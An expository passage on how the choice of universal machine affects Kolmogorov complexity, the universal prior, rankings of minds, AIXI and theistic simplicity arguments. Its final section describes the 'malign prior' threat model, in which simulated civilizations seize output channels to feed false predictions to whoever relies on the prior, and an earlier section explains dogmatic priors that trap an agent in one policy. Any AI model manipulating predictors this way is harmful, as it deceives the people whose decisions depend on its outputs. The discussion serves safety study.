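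Most of algorithmic information theory doesn't depend on the choice of machine. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, ask which results still hold when every complexity value changes by a bounded amount. For example, it remains true that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, or even approximate it to within a constant. But they note that "x is simpler than y" would have an objective meaning only if everyone agreed on one programming language. Kolmogorov required only that no other machine's shortest descriptions be shorter than the reference machine's by more than a constant. Solomonoff's stricter definition required the reference machine to run any other machine's programs when a fixed prefix is added. The paper shows that for the standard unconditional measures of complexity, both definitions allow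 the same set of complexity functions, so the stricter one doesn't narrow the choice.

### A machine on which any chosen mind is simplest

Take any universal machine U and any mind a that has an encoding as a finite string. Define a new machine V by two rules:

V(0) = a

V(1p) = U(p) for every program p

If the first bit is 0, V prints a and halts. If it is 1, V runs the rest as U would. No program of V is the beginning of another, and V can run every program of U with one extra bit, so V is universal. The first bit is 0 with probability 1/2, so the probability of a under V is at least 1/2. Every other string becomes one bit more complex and half as probable. V has no working program shorter than one bit, so a is now the simplest string, simpler even than the number 3, whose program has grown from 20 bits to 21.

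Müller uses this machine in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, taking *a* to be a record of a million coin tosses. The record has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine and more than 1/2 on V. He thinks the first answer is clearly better, but nothing in the definition of a universal machine favours it.

V is consistent with the invariance theorem, because the theorem's constant depends on which machines are compared. Since a is built into V, U needs a translator that contains a description of a to run V's programs. The translator's length, t, is therefore roughly a's complexity on U.

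The same trick can make any finite list of minds rank highest, in any order. If a, b and c get the programs 0, 10 and 110, and U runs whatever follows 111, then a, b and c are the three simplest strings, in that order, and the shortest program for every other string is only three bits longer than before.

A machine can also change the ranking without storing a mind. Suppose W treats whatever follows a 0 as a program for a universe, runs it, and applies Ben's locator to the result. It runs whatever follows a 1 as U would. Ben's moment then takes 2,001 bits, while Ann's takes 2,401, so Ben has 2^400 times Ann's measure, where before he had 1/1,024 of it. Bauwens and colleagues recommend a similar technique for keeping the constants in a proof small. A mathematician can build a machine on which, say, a hundred chosen functions take only ten bits each.

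On V, the program for the simplest mind just prints a stored string, without any general-purpose computation. The search program that finds a mind is 10,300 bits long on U and 10,301 on V, and on any other machine it is longer than on U by at most the length of a translator for U. So if a mind has a fairly short program on U, it also has one on every machine with a short translator for U, although the simplest mind on that machine can be completely different.

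### Why data don't settle the matter

The usual reply is that the choice of machine becomes unimportant with enough data. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains why this is true of prediction. When Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that a program computes, its number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a constant number of errors, however long the sequence is.

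Suppose a badly chosen machine favours a false theory over the true one by 1,000 bits. The true theory predicts every bit with certainty, while the false one treats each bit as a coin toss. Each bit observed doubles the odds in favour of the true theory, so after 1,000 bits the two theories are equally probable, and after 1,030 the true theory is about a billion times more probable. Someone who plans to predict a million bits can therefore ignore the machine's initial bias.

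When minds are ranked by prior probability, data can't offset the choice of machine, because the ranking comes before any data. If a machine gives one mind a 1,000-bit advantage, that advantage remains. UDASSA doesn't supply a sequence of data either, since it gives a single weight to a whole observer-moment, including its memories. Even for prediction, the guarantee on errors is useless when there are few data. Leike and Hutter point out that if every program on some machine is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors.

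If we instead chose the machine by how probable it makes experiences like yours, we would pick the version of V that prints your present experience when its program is 0. To rule this out, we would have to penalize complicated machines, and measuring a machine's complexity requires another reference machine.

Averaging over machines has the same difficulty. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the universal machines themselves and mixes their predictions. If the mixture includes all of them, this method yields exactly the same set of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. The same range of answers therefore remains possible, and the answer depends on the weights given to the machines instead of on the choice of one machine. This result fits the subjective view of probability described in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which holds that a prior expresses assumptions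 that have no absolute justification, so no prior is universal.

### Choosing the simplest machine

V looks contrived, so a natural alternative is the simplest universal machine. People have searched for small universal machines since the 1950s, and *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the results. The usual measure of a Turing machine's size is its number of states and symbols. A machine with two states and four symbols has eight rules, one for each pair of state and symbol. Each rule specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 options, or 4 bits. The whole table therefore takes 8 × 4 = 32 bits.

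Rule 110 is even smaller. It governs a row of cells, each on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three states have eight possible combinations, so the rule is eight bits, one bit for each combination. Those bits are 01101110, which is 110 in binary.

| Universal system | Bits for the rules | What surrounds the input |
|---|---|---|
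| Rule 110 | 8 | Repeating patterns on both sides |
| Turing machine with 2 states, 4 symbols | 32 | Repeating patterns on both sides |
| Turing machine with 3 states, 3 symbols | about 38 | Repeating patterns on both sides |
| Turing machine with 6 states, 2 symbols | 55 | Repeating patterns on both sides |
| Turing machine with 4 states, 5 symbols | about 106 | A repeating pattern on one side |
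| Minsky's 1962 machine with 7 states, 4 symbols | about 163 | Blank tape |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. The smallest machines are universal only if someone fills the endless tape around the input with the right patterns, and those patterns do part of the work. Neary and Woods explain how this saves rules. A small machine often keeps the program it is simulating on its tape, marks symbols as it reads an instruction and has to restore them afterwards. If the tape contains endless copies of the program, the machine can move on to a fresh copy, and it needs no rules for restoring the old one. (Minsky's machine is no longer the smallest that works on a blank tape. Neary and Woods have found smaller ones.)

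An extreme case is a machine by Kleine-Büning and Ottmann that has two states and three symbols. It moves around a two-dimensional tape, following paths already laid out there, and never writes anything. Its rules are tiny because the program it simulates is already on the tape. Square blocks cover a quarter of the plane, and every block contains the entire program.

The conventions for a machine's input and output can also add complexity that its size doesn't include. Rule 110 doesn't take programs made of coin flips, so we need a convention that turns each program into a starting row. A biased convention could turn the program 0 into a row from which Rule 110 computes mind a, and treat every program that begins with 1 in the normal way. The rule would still be eight bits, but the system would favour a just as V does. The smallest weakly universal machines, which need repeating patterns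 on both sides of the input, never halt. Since m(x) counts only programs that halt, we would also need a convention for when a computation ends and what its output is.

John Tromp used combinatory logic, a language that builds every program from a few basic functions. According to Bauwens and colleagues, his universal program in this language takes only 425 bits. That number isn't comparable with those in the table, which measure the size of a language's rules rather than the length of a program written in it. Tromp also worked out some of the constants that mathematicians usually leave unspecified. On his machine, describing x and y together takes at most 1,876 bits more than describing x and then y given x's shortest program. Calculations like "2,000 bits for the universe plus 400 for the locator" ignore such constants, yet even on a machine designed for short programs, the proven limit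 on this one is more than four times the length of Ann's locator.

Whether Rule 110 is simpler than a two-state Turing machine or combinatory logic depends on whether we count states, symbols, rules, dimensions or bits, and on how much complexity we assign to the background and the conventions. Neary and Woods insist that nobody can claim to have found the smallest universal program without specifying the model of computation and proving that nothing smaller works in it. But choosing a model means choosing a language for describing machines, which is the original problem again. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* adds that every language has its own bias: English makes agents with minds easy to describe, Turing machines favour worlds made of discrete cells, and some other language would favour continuous mathematics.

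A prior that penalizes run time depends on the machine even more. The smallest machines that Neary and Woods found for a blank tape need on the order of t^6 steps to simulate t steps of another Turing machine. A mind whose program runs for 2^50 steps would then take about 2^300 steps, which adds 250 bits to its penalty under Filan and colleagues' variant of the speed prior. This added penalty grows with the program's run time, so the difference between machines is no longer a constant.

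### Machines that emulate one another at random

Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can emulate one another. V can emulate U after reading a single 1, but U can emulate V only after reading a description of a, which takes a million bits in his example. He guessed that unnatural machines are generally hard to emulate, and defined a random process based on this guess.

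A universal machine that has read one bit can be treated as a new machine, since it responds to all further input in some definite way. Feeding in random bits therefore gives a process that moves from machine to machine, and the process is restricted to universal ones. When both bits lead to universal machines, each has a probability of 1/2. From V, the process always moves to U, which follows a 1, because a 0 leads to a machine that has printed *a* and can do nothing else. If the process spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share would be a natural probability for the machine. V would presumably get a tiny share, and the average of all the machines' priors, weighted by these shares, would not depend on any particular machine.

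Müller proved that the process never settles into a stable distribution over machines. His proof uses a sequence of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃, …, which he compares to a computer virus. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the sequence. The chance of moving on is 1/2 from M₁, 3/4 from M₂, 7/8 from M₃, and so on. These chances approach 1 so quickly that their product is about 0.29, so once the process reaches M₁, it has at least about that chance of continuing along the sequence forever. As a result, every machine's share of the time shrinks to zero.

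The process does reach stable shares for some smaller collections of machines. In Müller's example, all the machines switch to one universal machine whenever a certain word appears in their input. That machine then gets a positive share, but only because Müller chose it and the word.

He also gives a more general reason for the failure. Renaming a machine's outputs by a fixed computable rule, such as one that swaps the strings for Ann and Ben, produces another machine. If every machine is renamed by the same rule, the relations between them don't change, so a method based only on how machines emulate one another can't distinguish a machine from its renamed version. If the method covers all universal machines, it must give every string the same probability, because any string can be renamed to any other. There are infinitely many strings, so this probability can only be zero.

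One physicist might describe a box of gas by listing the particles' positions before their velocities, and another might list the velocities first. The two encodings differ by a computable renaming, and the same state of the gas can have a different complexity in each. Encodings of minds are at least as arbitrary. Changing how we encode Ann and Ben on a fixed machine can have the same effect on their ranking as changing the machine.

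Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. He has proved this for his own method and argues informally that it holds for all others. His argument seems convincing against any method that treats all encodings alike. Someone could still appeal to facts outside mathematics, such as which encodings are easy to build in our physics, but the resulting prior would be suited to our universe, which is a problem for anyone who wants to compare minds across all possible universes.

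### Agents that never recover from a bad prior

If a mind is treated as an agent, the choice of universal machine can do it lasting damage. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which weights every computable environment by the universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They show that some universal machines make AIXI useless.

One universal machine mixes the agent's first m actions with m random bits from the program before they reach the environment. The actions then make no difference to what happens during those steps, so every policy is optimal for an agent that cares about only those m steps.

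Their other example, the *dogmatic prior*, is more worrying. It can be built around any policy a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. Half the prior's weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives it no further reward once it departs. Another 0.5 per cent goes to the ordinary universal mixture of environments. While the agent follows the policy, both give the same predictions, so the odds between them stay at 100 to 1 whatever it sees. On a scale from 0 to 1, departing from the policy has an expected value of less than 0.01. The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and it never learns that departing would not end its rewards.

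If the imposed policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, the agent is right a third of the time forever, while random guessing is right half the time. More data don't help, because the agent never tries the actions that would produce the relevant data. An agent that cares only about its next reward does learn to predict the sequence, because a threat about later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

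The choice of universal machine also affects rankings of minds by intelligence. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own machine. Leike and Hutter prove that if AIXI uses a dogmatic prior instead, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. A recognizer that accepted only agents with high scores would therefore accept different agents depending on the machine.

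One possible safeguard is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from a trusted reference machine. This excludes V if a is complicated, but it doesn't exclude every bad machine. For example, with a threshold of 1/1,000 instead of 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can run the ordinary machine's programs with ten extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the imposed policy and the threshold, and a policy of doing nothing has a very short description. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that someone still has to choose the trusted machine.

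A better remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that does well in the long run on every machine, but it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration also helps only agents that act and learn, so this remedy doesn't apply to a ranking of observer-moments.

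### One machine, an agreed machine or every machine

Finney took the problem seriously because he wanted measure to explain what people experience. If one machine gives a higher measure to seeing a coin land heads and another to seeing it land tails, he wrote, they can't both be right. He concluded that one particular machine must generate the multiverse. He hoped that some machine would one day turn out to be the obvious "unit" machine, with all the others as variants of it, though he admitted that this was relatively unlikely.

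Müller's renaming argument makes it even less likely that mathematics will single out such a machine. Finney could reply that which machine generates the multiverse is a fact about reality, like the value of a physical constant. But we could not measure this fact the way physicists measure a constant. To learn anything about the machine from our experiences, we would need a prior over machines, and so we would already need to have chosen a machine.

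*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that researchers adopt a "Schelling point" universal machine, one that each would pick because the others are likely to pick it too. They could still write programs in their favourite languages, counting the interpreters as background knowledge. If they choose a machine on which the standard constructions are short, the constants in the theorems stay small and different people's results become comparable. This is a sensible policy for measuring information, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to expect to be the mind ranked first on the agreed machine.

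Bauwens and colleagues mention that a large language model could stand in for the universal prior when judging whether an event is too simple to be chance, because it assigns a probability to any text. Its training on human writing helps with this, although people would still have to agree on a model and its training data. But the same training would seriously bias a ranking of minds by making human-like minds look simple.

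In his later work on observers, Müller gave up the search for a special machine. His theory's predictions are only those that hold on every universal machine. McQueen and Müller compare this with algorithmic information theory, where the theorems hold whichever universal machine one uses. They also stress that no actual machine has to be running. The machines only define the probabilities, which can also be defined without mentioning machines.

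The rule avoids the charge of arbitrariness, but it excludes many claims. Those that pass are mostly about the long run, such as that a regularity will probably continue once it has lasted long enough, where how long is enough depends on the machine. An observer with a short history gets no definite odds for what comes next, because either continuation is likely on some universal machine. No ranking of individual minds passes the rule, since V can put any mind first. Müller doesn't need such a ranking, but UDASSA does, and so does any argument about which mind is the most probable.

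### Which comparisons survive

If all universal machines are equally acceptable, we can't rank any mind above another. To rank them, we have to exclude machines like V, which someone designed around a particular mind, and consider only machines that people would choose for other reasons. This exclusion rests on a judgement about what is reasonable, not on a theorem. How much the ranking can still change then depends on how long the translators between the reasonable machines are.

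Bauwens and colleagues collect several estimates of how much complexity differs between machines. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily, but he expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes. Levin noted that complexity often appears as an exponent, as it does in every probability here, and that only differences of a few tens of bits are then tolerable. He thought a version of his own construction might achieve this, but apparently nobody ever used it. Bauwens and colleagues are less optimistic about ordinary programming languages. When memories were small, an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into a few kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

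The next table applies these estimates to comparisons from the preceding pages. It shows whether changing the universal machine could reverse the order if the translators in the two directions total 600 bits, in line with Kolmogorov's guess, or 200,000 bits, the upper end of the estimate for programming languages.

| Comparison | Gap in bits | Safe at 600? | Safe at 200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's locator and Ben's | 10 | No | No |
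| A mind in a brain and the same mind in software | 20 | No | No |
| A 1,000-bit mind and a 3,000-bit human moment | 2,000 | Yes | No |
| A 3,000-bit two-part program and a direct listing of one gigabyte | about 8 billion | Yes | Yes |

The gaps are guesses, but they differ so much in size that the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. The two-part program keeps its advantage over a direct listing, unless quantum noise makes the program nearly as long as the listing. Whether some mind is much simpler than a human one might depend on which reasonable machine we choose. For Ann and Ben, or for a philosopher deciding whether he is the original or the copy, the order can reverse even if the translators are only tens of bits long, the shortest Levin thought possible.

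## Whether a general intelligence has a short description

The simplest mind might be a short general-purpose program that follows a single rule for learning and acting in almost any world. The best-known candidate is AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, whose definition fits on one line. But an agent with a one-line definition may still require a long program, and much of a human mind may be inherited or learned detail that no such rule contains.

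### AIXI in one line

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) accepts that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy, but claims that ideal rational behaviour has a simple and complete definition. He compares this definition to the rule z → z² + c, which generates endlessly intricate fractals, and to the simple physical laws that produce the complexity of chemistry.

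AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, and the environment responds with an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. AIXI lives for m cycles and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Its choice in cycle k is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−|q|)

The round brackets after each operator contain what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, where U is the reference machine.

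The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program for a possible environment, which takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A program counts only if it reproduces everything AIXI has seen so far and leads to the future under consideration. Its weight is 2^(−|q|), as in the universal prior. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future. Each Σ to its left averages over the environment's possible responses, and each max represents AIXI then choosing its best action. The Σ and max operators alternate because AIXI sees each response before it acts again. The arg max at the front returns the best action, not the reward it leads to.

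Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen. The first is 10 bits long and the second is 12, so the first has four times the weight, and their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs. Pressing the right button gives 0 under the first and 3 under the second. With one cycle to go, the expected reward is 1 for left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for right, so AIXI presses left. With three cycles to go, pressing left every time gives a total of 3. Pressing right once reveals which program is true, so AIXI would then get 0 + 1 + 1 with probability 0.8 and 3 + 3 + 3 with probability 0.2. The average is 3.4, so it presses right. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because the formula already includes the value of what it would learn.

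### Why the formula isn't a short program

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of programs, and no program computes AIXI's choices. The last sum in AIXI's formula runs over infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to determine which of them will ever respond. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and would eventually stop changing it, though nobody could tell when. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that AIXI is not limit-computable, because when two actions are exactly or almost equally good, better estimates can keep changing which one looks best. They construct a limit-computable version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, but no program can compute such a choice and know that it has finished.

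AIXI therefore has a short definition but no program, so the universal prior gives it zero probability. AIXI also can't consider the possibility that it exists, because its hypotheses are all computable environments and, as Genewein and colleagues note, none of them contains AIXI. They report that a 2025 extension of the theory allows an agent to reason about worlds that contain itself and similar agents.

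*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a computable variant called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. To prevent overestimates, AIXItl first checks every string of length l_P and keeps the valid proofs that some program's estimate never exceeds its expected reward under AIXI's own weighting. In each cycle, it runs all the programs that have such a proof and takes the action with the highest estimate.

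AIXItl's length grows only with the logarithm of l · t · l_P, because it has to contain these three numbers but not the programs it tests. If l is a billion bits, t is 10^15 steps and l_P is ten billion bits, the numbers take up about 113 bits, on top of a fixed part that contains an interpreter and a proof checker. Hutter proves that AIXItl then claims at least as much reward as any program within these limits that has a short enough proof. If a billion-bit program could match human intelligence and justify its claims, an agent describable in perhaps a few thousand bits could too.

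AIXItl is the best case for a short general intelligence, but its running time is enormous. Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l · t steps, or 10^15 · 2^(1,000,000,000). Checking the proofs beforehand takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, or 10^20 · 2^(10,000,000,000). The universal prior ignores running time. Filan and colleagues' variant of the speed prior adds one bit to the penalty for each doubling of running time, which gives AIXItl a penalty of about ten billion bits. The billion-bit program that AIXItl imitates has a penalty of little more than a billion bits, so it is far more probable under this prior.

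### A limit on short predictors

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves a limit on how general a short program can be. The paper considers computable programs that predict the next bit of a sequence. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits.

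The proof builds a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the bits before it. The program for this sequence is just the predictor plus a few instructions, so a 500-bit predictor fails on some sequence whose complexity is little more than 500 bits. Conversely, about n + 2 log₂ n bits are enough for a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. This predictor stores how many programs of at most n bits print forever, runs all programs up to that length until that many have produced enough output, and predicts with one that fits the data.

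AIXItl is subject to the same limit. A sequence whose every bit is the opposite of what AIXItl predicts is about as simple as AIXItl, but computing it requires running AIXItl, which takes vastly more than t steps per bit. AIXItl can fail on this sequence without violating its guarantee, which covers only rivals that stay within t steps. A short program can therefore be very general among worlds that are quick to compute, as long as it can take much longer than they do. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include time, so an agent with a shorter program has to run for longer to be as general.

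The theorem doesn't show that an intelligence suited to our world must have a long description. A very simple predictor can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed string, even if the string is a million random bits. Legg also proves that for every n there are sequences with descriptions of about n bits that no predictor much shorter than n bits can learn. Such a predictor needs information that no amount of observation supplies. Nobody has shown that people face sequences of this kind, and a mind could be intelligent by ordinary standards and still fail on all of them.

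Legg and Hutter's intelligence score can also be used to search for an agent with a short description. The score replaces the best actions in AIXI's formula with those of the agent being tested. No program computes it exactly, but if rewards are never negative, a program can approach it from below by running more and more environments. A search program could therefore list all agents and stop at the first one whose estimate passes a threshold. This test can serve as the recognizer in the search described earlier, and it contains little more than an interpreter, the scoring rule and the threshold. So for any attainable threshold that is short to write down, some agent that passes it has a short description.

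But an agent may get a high score without doing well in complicated environments. Failing completely in an environment with a 1,000-bit program lowers an agent's score by only about 2^(−1,000) of the possible score, so a threshold would rule out this failure only if it were about that close to the maximum. No program computes the maximum, and specifying it that precisely could take about 1,000 bits. An agent that has to do well in complicated environments may therefore need a long description, which is consistent with Legg's theorem.

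### Inherited and learned detail

The example of the agent that watched a million coin tosses already separated the length of an agent's program from the length of its memories. More generally, if an agent follows a fixed rule, its state after an experience satisfies

K(state) ≤ K(rule) + K(experience) + a constant

A short rule can lead to a very long state. A list of all the facts an adult knows, along with their habits and skills, shows that the adult's observer-moment may be complex, but not that the rule by which the adult learned them is complex.

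The human genome gives a rough limit on how much information people inherit biologically. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four chemical bases. At two bits per letter, the whole sequence takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of it is repetitive, and it also describes the rest of the body, so the part that makes brains able to learn could be much shorter. But the genome does nothing without a cell to read it, so a complete program would also have to specify the cell and the chemistry.

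Memory has no comparable count because nobody knows how much information the brain's wiring stores. An adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each held one bit, they would hold 10^14 bits, about 17,000 times as much as the genome. The genome is too small to list that many independent settings, so growth, chance and experience must supply most of them.

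These numbers are lengths of direct listings, not Kolmogorov complexities. If our universe has a short program and little true randomness, a few thousand bits could be enough to specify the genome by giving the laws of physics and the genome's location. The figure of 6 billion is only an upper limit, and it sets no lower limit on the description length of the simplest general intelligence.

The line between the rule and the learned content is also hard to draw. Hutter observes that AIXI doesn't need built-in knowledge, because a teacher can present that knowledge in the first few cycles, in almost any format. The same facts could be in the agent's program or in its first observations. Moving them to the observations shortens the program, but the world then has to contain a teacher who supplies them.

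An agent with a short description may not survive long without a teacher. Hutter describes AIXI as "born" with essentially no knowledge, and says a robot with AIXI for a brain would need guidance at first or it would run out of battery. If the battery dies suddenly, the robot can't learn afterwards that it should have recharged. Hutter therefore thinks robots need some built-in abilities, as animals need reflexes, and that these might not be rudimentary at all. People have fewer fixed behaviours than simpler animals but a long, protected childhood.

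Hutter's example of a task with only one correct action shows how many attempts a little inherited knowledge can save. Suppose only one of a lock's 2^30 possible codes brings a reward. An agent that knows nothing about the code may need about a billion attempts. An agent with the code built in succeeds on its first attempt, and its program is only about 30 bits longer. Those extra bits make it about a billion times less probable under the universal prior, even though evolution would favour it wherever the same lock keeps turning up.

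AIXItl has the same weakness. It evaluates an action by averaging over all the environments that fit its history, so at the start it has no basis for favoring a program that happens to contain information about our world. It can match the best justified claim and still do worse than a newborn animal. Genewein and colleagues mention the related criticism that average performance over all computable worlds isn't the right measure for systems that must be useful in ours.

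Hutter raises a more serious possibility, that evolution has stored something like the halting probability, Ω, in our genes. The first n digits of Ω contain the answers to about 2^n questions that no program can settle in general. If human reasoning relied on such a store, intelligence would be complicated and nobody could derive an efficient version of it from a simple formula. But if physics is computable apart from random events, evolution could hardly have found many digits of Ω. They are incompressible, so by the coding theorem a randomly programmed computer outputs the first n of them with a probability of about 2^(−n). Evolution could more easily have stored the results of long but ordinary calculations. Those would save a mind time, which the universal prior doesn't count, and need not lengthen its shortest program.

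### Thor and Maxwell's equations

People have used the same question to argue about gods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, compares two explanations of lightning, Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and the god Thor. He argues that a program to simulate the equations would be enormously easier to write than one to simulate "an intelligent emotional mind like Thor". Thor seems simpler to many people because they understand anger easily and find the equations difficult.

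A reader replied that the word "emotional" is necessary here. If intelligence has a simple mathematical description, a short program might specify an intelligent god without human emotions. The universal prior would then make such a god fairly probable, perhaps more probable than the known laws of physics, which include a long list of particles. After others objected, the reader conceded that the shortest program for a god is probably longer than the shortest program for physics, but not enormously longer. Another commenter thought the difference would be enormous, because the god would also have to want a world that behaves as if Maxwell's equations were true.

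The reply is right about the ability to think. AIXItl suggests that this part of the program could be short, and Thor's temper is the sort of detail that evolution gave humans. But the program for a creator must also include the creator's aims and the steps from them to the world we see.

Suppose our laws take 2,000 bits to write out directly and a general intelligence takes 1,000. If the creator's aim is a world with exactly these laws, the aim contains the laws, so the total is 3,000 bits and the odds against the creator are 2^1,000 to 1. A vaguer aim, such as a world with observers in it, might take only 300 bits if an observer can be defined briefly. But many worlds would satisfy this aim, so the hypothesis needs further bits to explain why the creator chose ours. It is more probable than the direct program only if it needs fewer than 700 of these further bits.

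The creator could choose by a fixed rule, such as making the first suitable world on a list. The hypothesis would then take little more than 1,300 bits, but a search program could follow the same rule without being able to learn or plan. If its generator takes 300 bits and its test for observers another 300, it finds the same world in about 600. A creator shortens the description only if its thinking leads to our laws in fewer bits than any mindless procedure takes. Nothing rules this out, but a short formula for intelligence gives no reason to expect it. (The dovetailer is another mindless rival, since it computes our world along with every other.)

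### Swinburne's God

The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that God is the simplest explanation of the universe. This God is a single person with unlimited power, knowledge and freedom, and Swinburne thinks perfect goodness follows from these properties. He thinks an unlimited quantity is simpler than a particular finite one, because a limit would need its own explanation. He compares this with science, where a value of zero or infinity is simpler than an arbitrary number in between.

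Program length supports part of Swinburne's argument. "No limit" can be shorter to specify than a limit with twenty digits, just as a program that counts forever can be shorter than one that stops at a particular large number. But unlimited knowledge includes knowing which programs halt, and no program can compute that. The universal prior therefore assigns probability zero to Swinburne's God, as it does to AIXI and the halting device in Dai's objection. A believer could reasonably take this as a fault in the prior rather than evidence about God. Some defenders of theism instead accept a computable God, but such a God's knowledge has limits, so Swinburne's reason for calling God simple no longer applies.

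If perfect goodness follows from God's knowledge and freedom, Swinburne doesn't have to add God's aims separately. A program would still need a definition of goodness, or a procedure for discovering what is good, and that could be long. Even then, goodness might be a reason to create a world with free and conscious beings without determining the mass of the electron. Any detail that goodness leaves open adds as many bits to Swinburne's hypothesis as it would to a hypothesis without God. Swinburne could answer that simplicity is measured by how few entities and properties a theory has, not by program length. His argument depends on that choice of measure.

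### Every mathematical object

The blogger Scott Alexander tries to remove the need for a designer in *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*. He starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every possible mathematical object exists. Some of these objects, including our universe and perhaps some patterns in the Game of Life, contain conscious observers. Alexander treats each of us as a random draw from these observers. He weights the draw by simplicity, as advocates of UDASSA do, and concludes that most observers live in universes with short laws.

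He uses this to answer five traditional arguments for God. He argues that something exists because mathematical objects are logically necessary. The physical constants suit life because observers can find themselves only where life is possible. We can understand the universe because the weighting favours simple laws. A mathematical object needs no first cause, since it can have any starting state. Living things don't require a designer, because the weighting penalizes complicated laws but not the complicated things that simple laws produce.

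Alexander's hypothesis doesn't have to specify a mind or its aims, but to predict what we see, it still has to pick out our universe. Doing so saves no more bits than it did with the dovetailer. The hypothesis therefore explains why some universe with observers exists, but it doesn't make our particular laws any more probable than their description length already did.

His claim about where most observers live also requires more than short laws. The rule of the Game of Life takes only 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's two possible states and its number of live neighbours, from 0 to 8. If a short starting pattern produced observers who were easy to locate, they would have far more measure than we do. Alexander therefore has to assume that observers in the Game of Life need long starting patterns or long locators, or don't exist. This is Finney's third prediction, which nobody has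 tested.

Alexander concedes that the theory lacks a settled definition of simplicity, because the length of a program depends on the programming language and he doesn't know what would determine the right one. He replies that theists have a similar problem, since they must define "good" and "powerful" to single out one God among all possible deities. This is a fair reply to someone who claims that God is simpler, but it doesn't help his own positive claim, because there is no fact about which observers are typical until a language is chosen.

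A theist can also accept Tegmark's premise that every mathematical object exists. Every computable creator would then exist, along with the worlds it computes. The open question would be how much of our measure comes from programs that produce us by computing a creator's mind.

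## Minds in simple universes that could influence the prior's predictions

In his blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior could give a lot of weight to programs that produce our data by computing a creator's mind. The creators he describes are civilizations that evolve in very simple universes. They write out data like ours to influence whoever uses the universal prior to predict those data.

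### From a short program to a false prediction

Suppose people record bits from a camera, use the universal prior to predict the next ones, and base an important economic decision on the prediction. One program that fits the recording computes our physics and locates the camera within it. Christiano thought another kind of program might have more weight.

A very short program can compute a large, lawful universe. Christiano expected that Turing machines with two to four states could produce universes rich enough for life. Life that evolves there may spread until it controls most of its universe. The program also needs an output channel, a rule that turns events in the universe into output bits. In a universe like the Game of Life, the channel could be one cell that the program samples at fixed intervals.

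The inhabitants eventually work out their physics and notice that it has a very short description in some programming language. They infer that their universe has a lot of weight in any universal prior defined with that language. So they find and take control of the simplest output channels. They also work out who uses the prior for important decisions, and write the data those users will have observed. Their program keeps its weight as long as the data match. When the decision comes, they write whatever they want the users to believe.

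Christiano called the prior "malign" for this reason. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) shows how we could do the same. One program simulates our universe and, every hour starting in 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron on or off the Moon. This program is too long to have much weight in the prior, but we could look for shorter ones.

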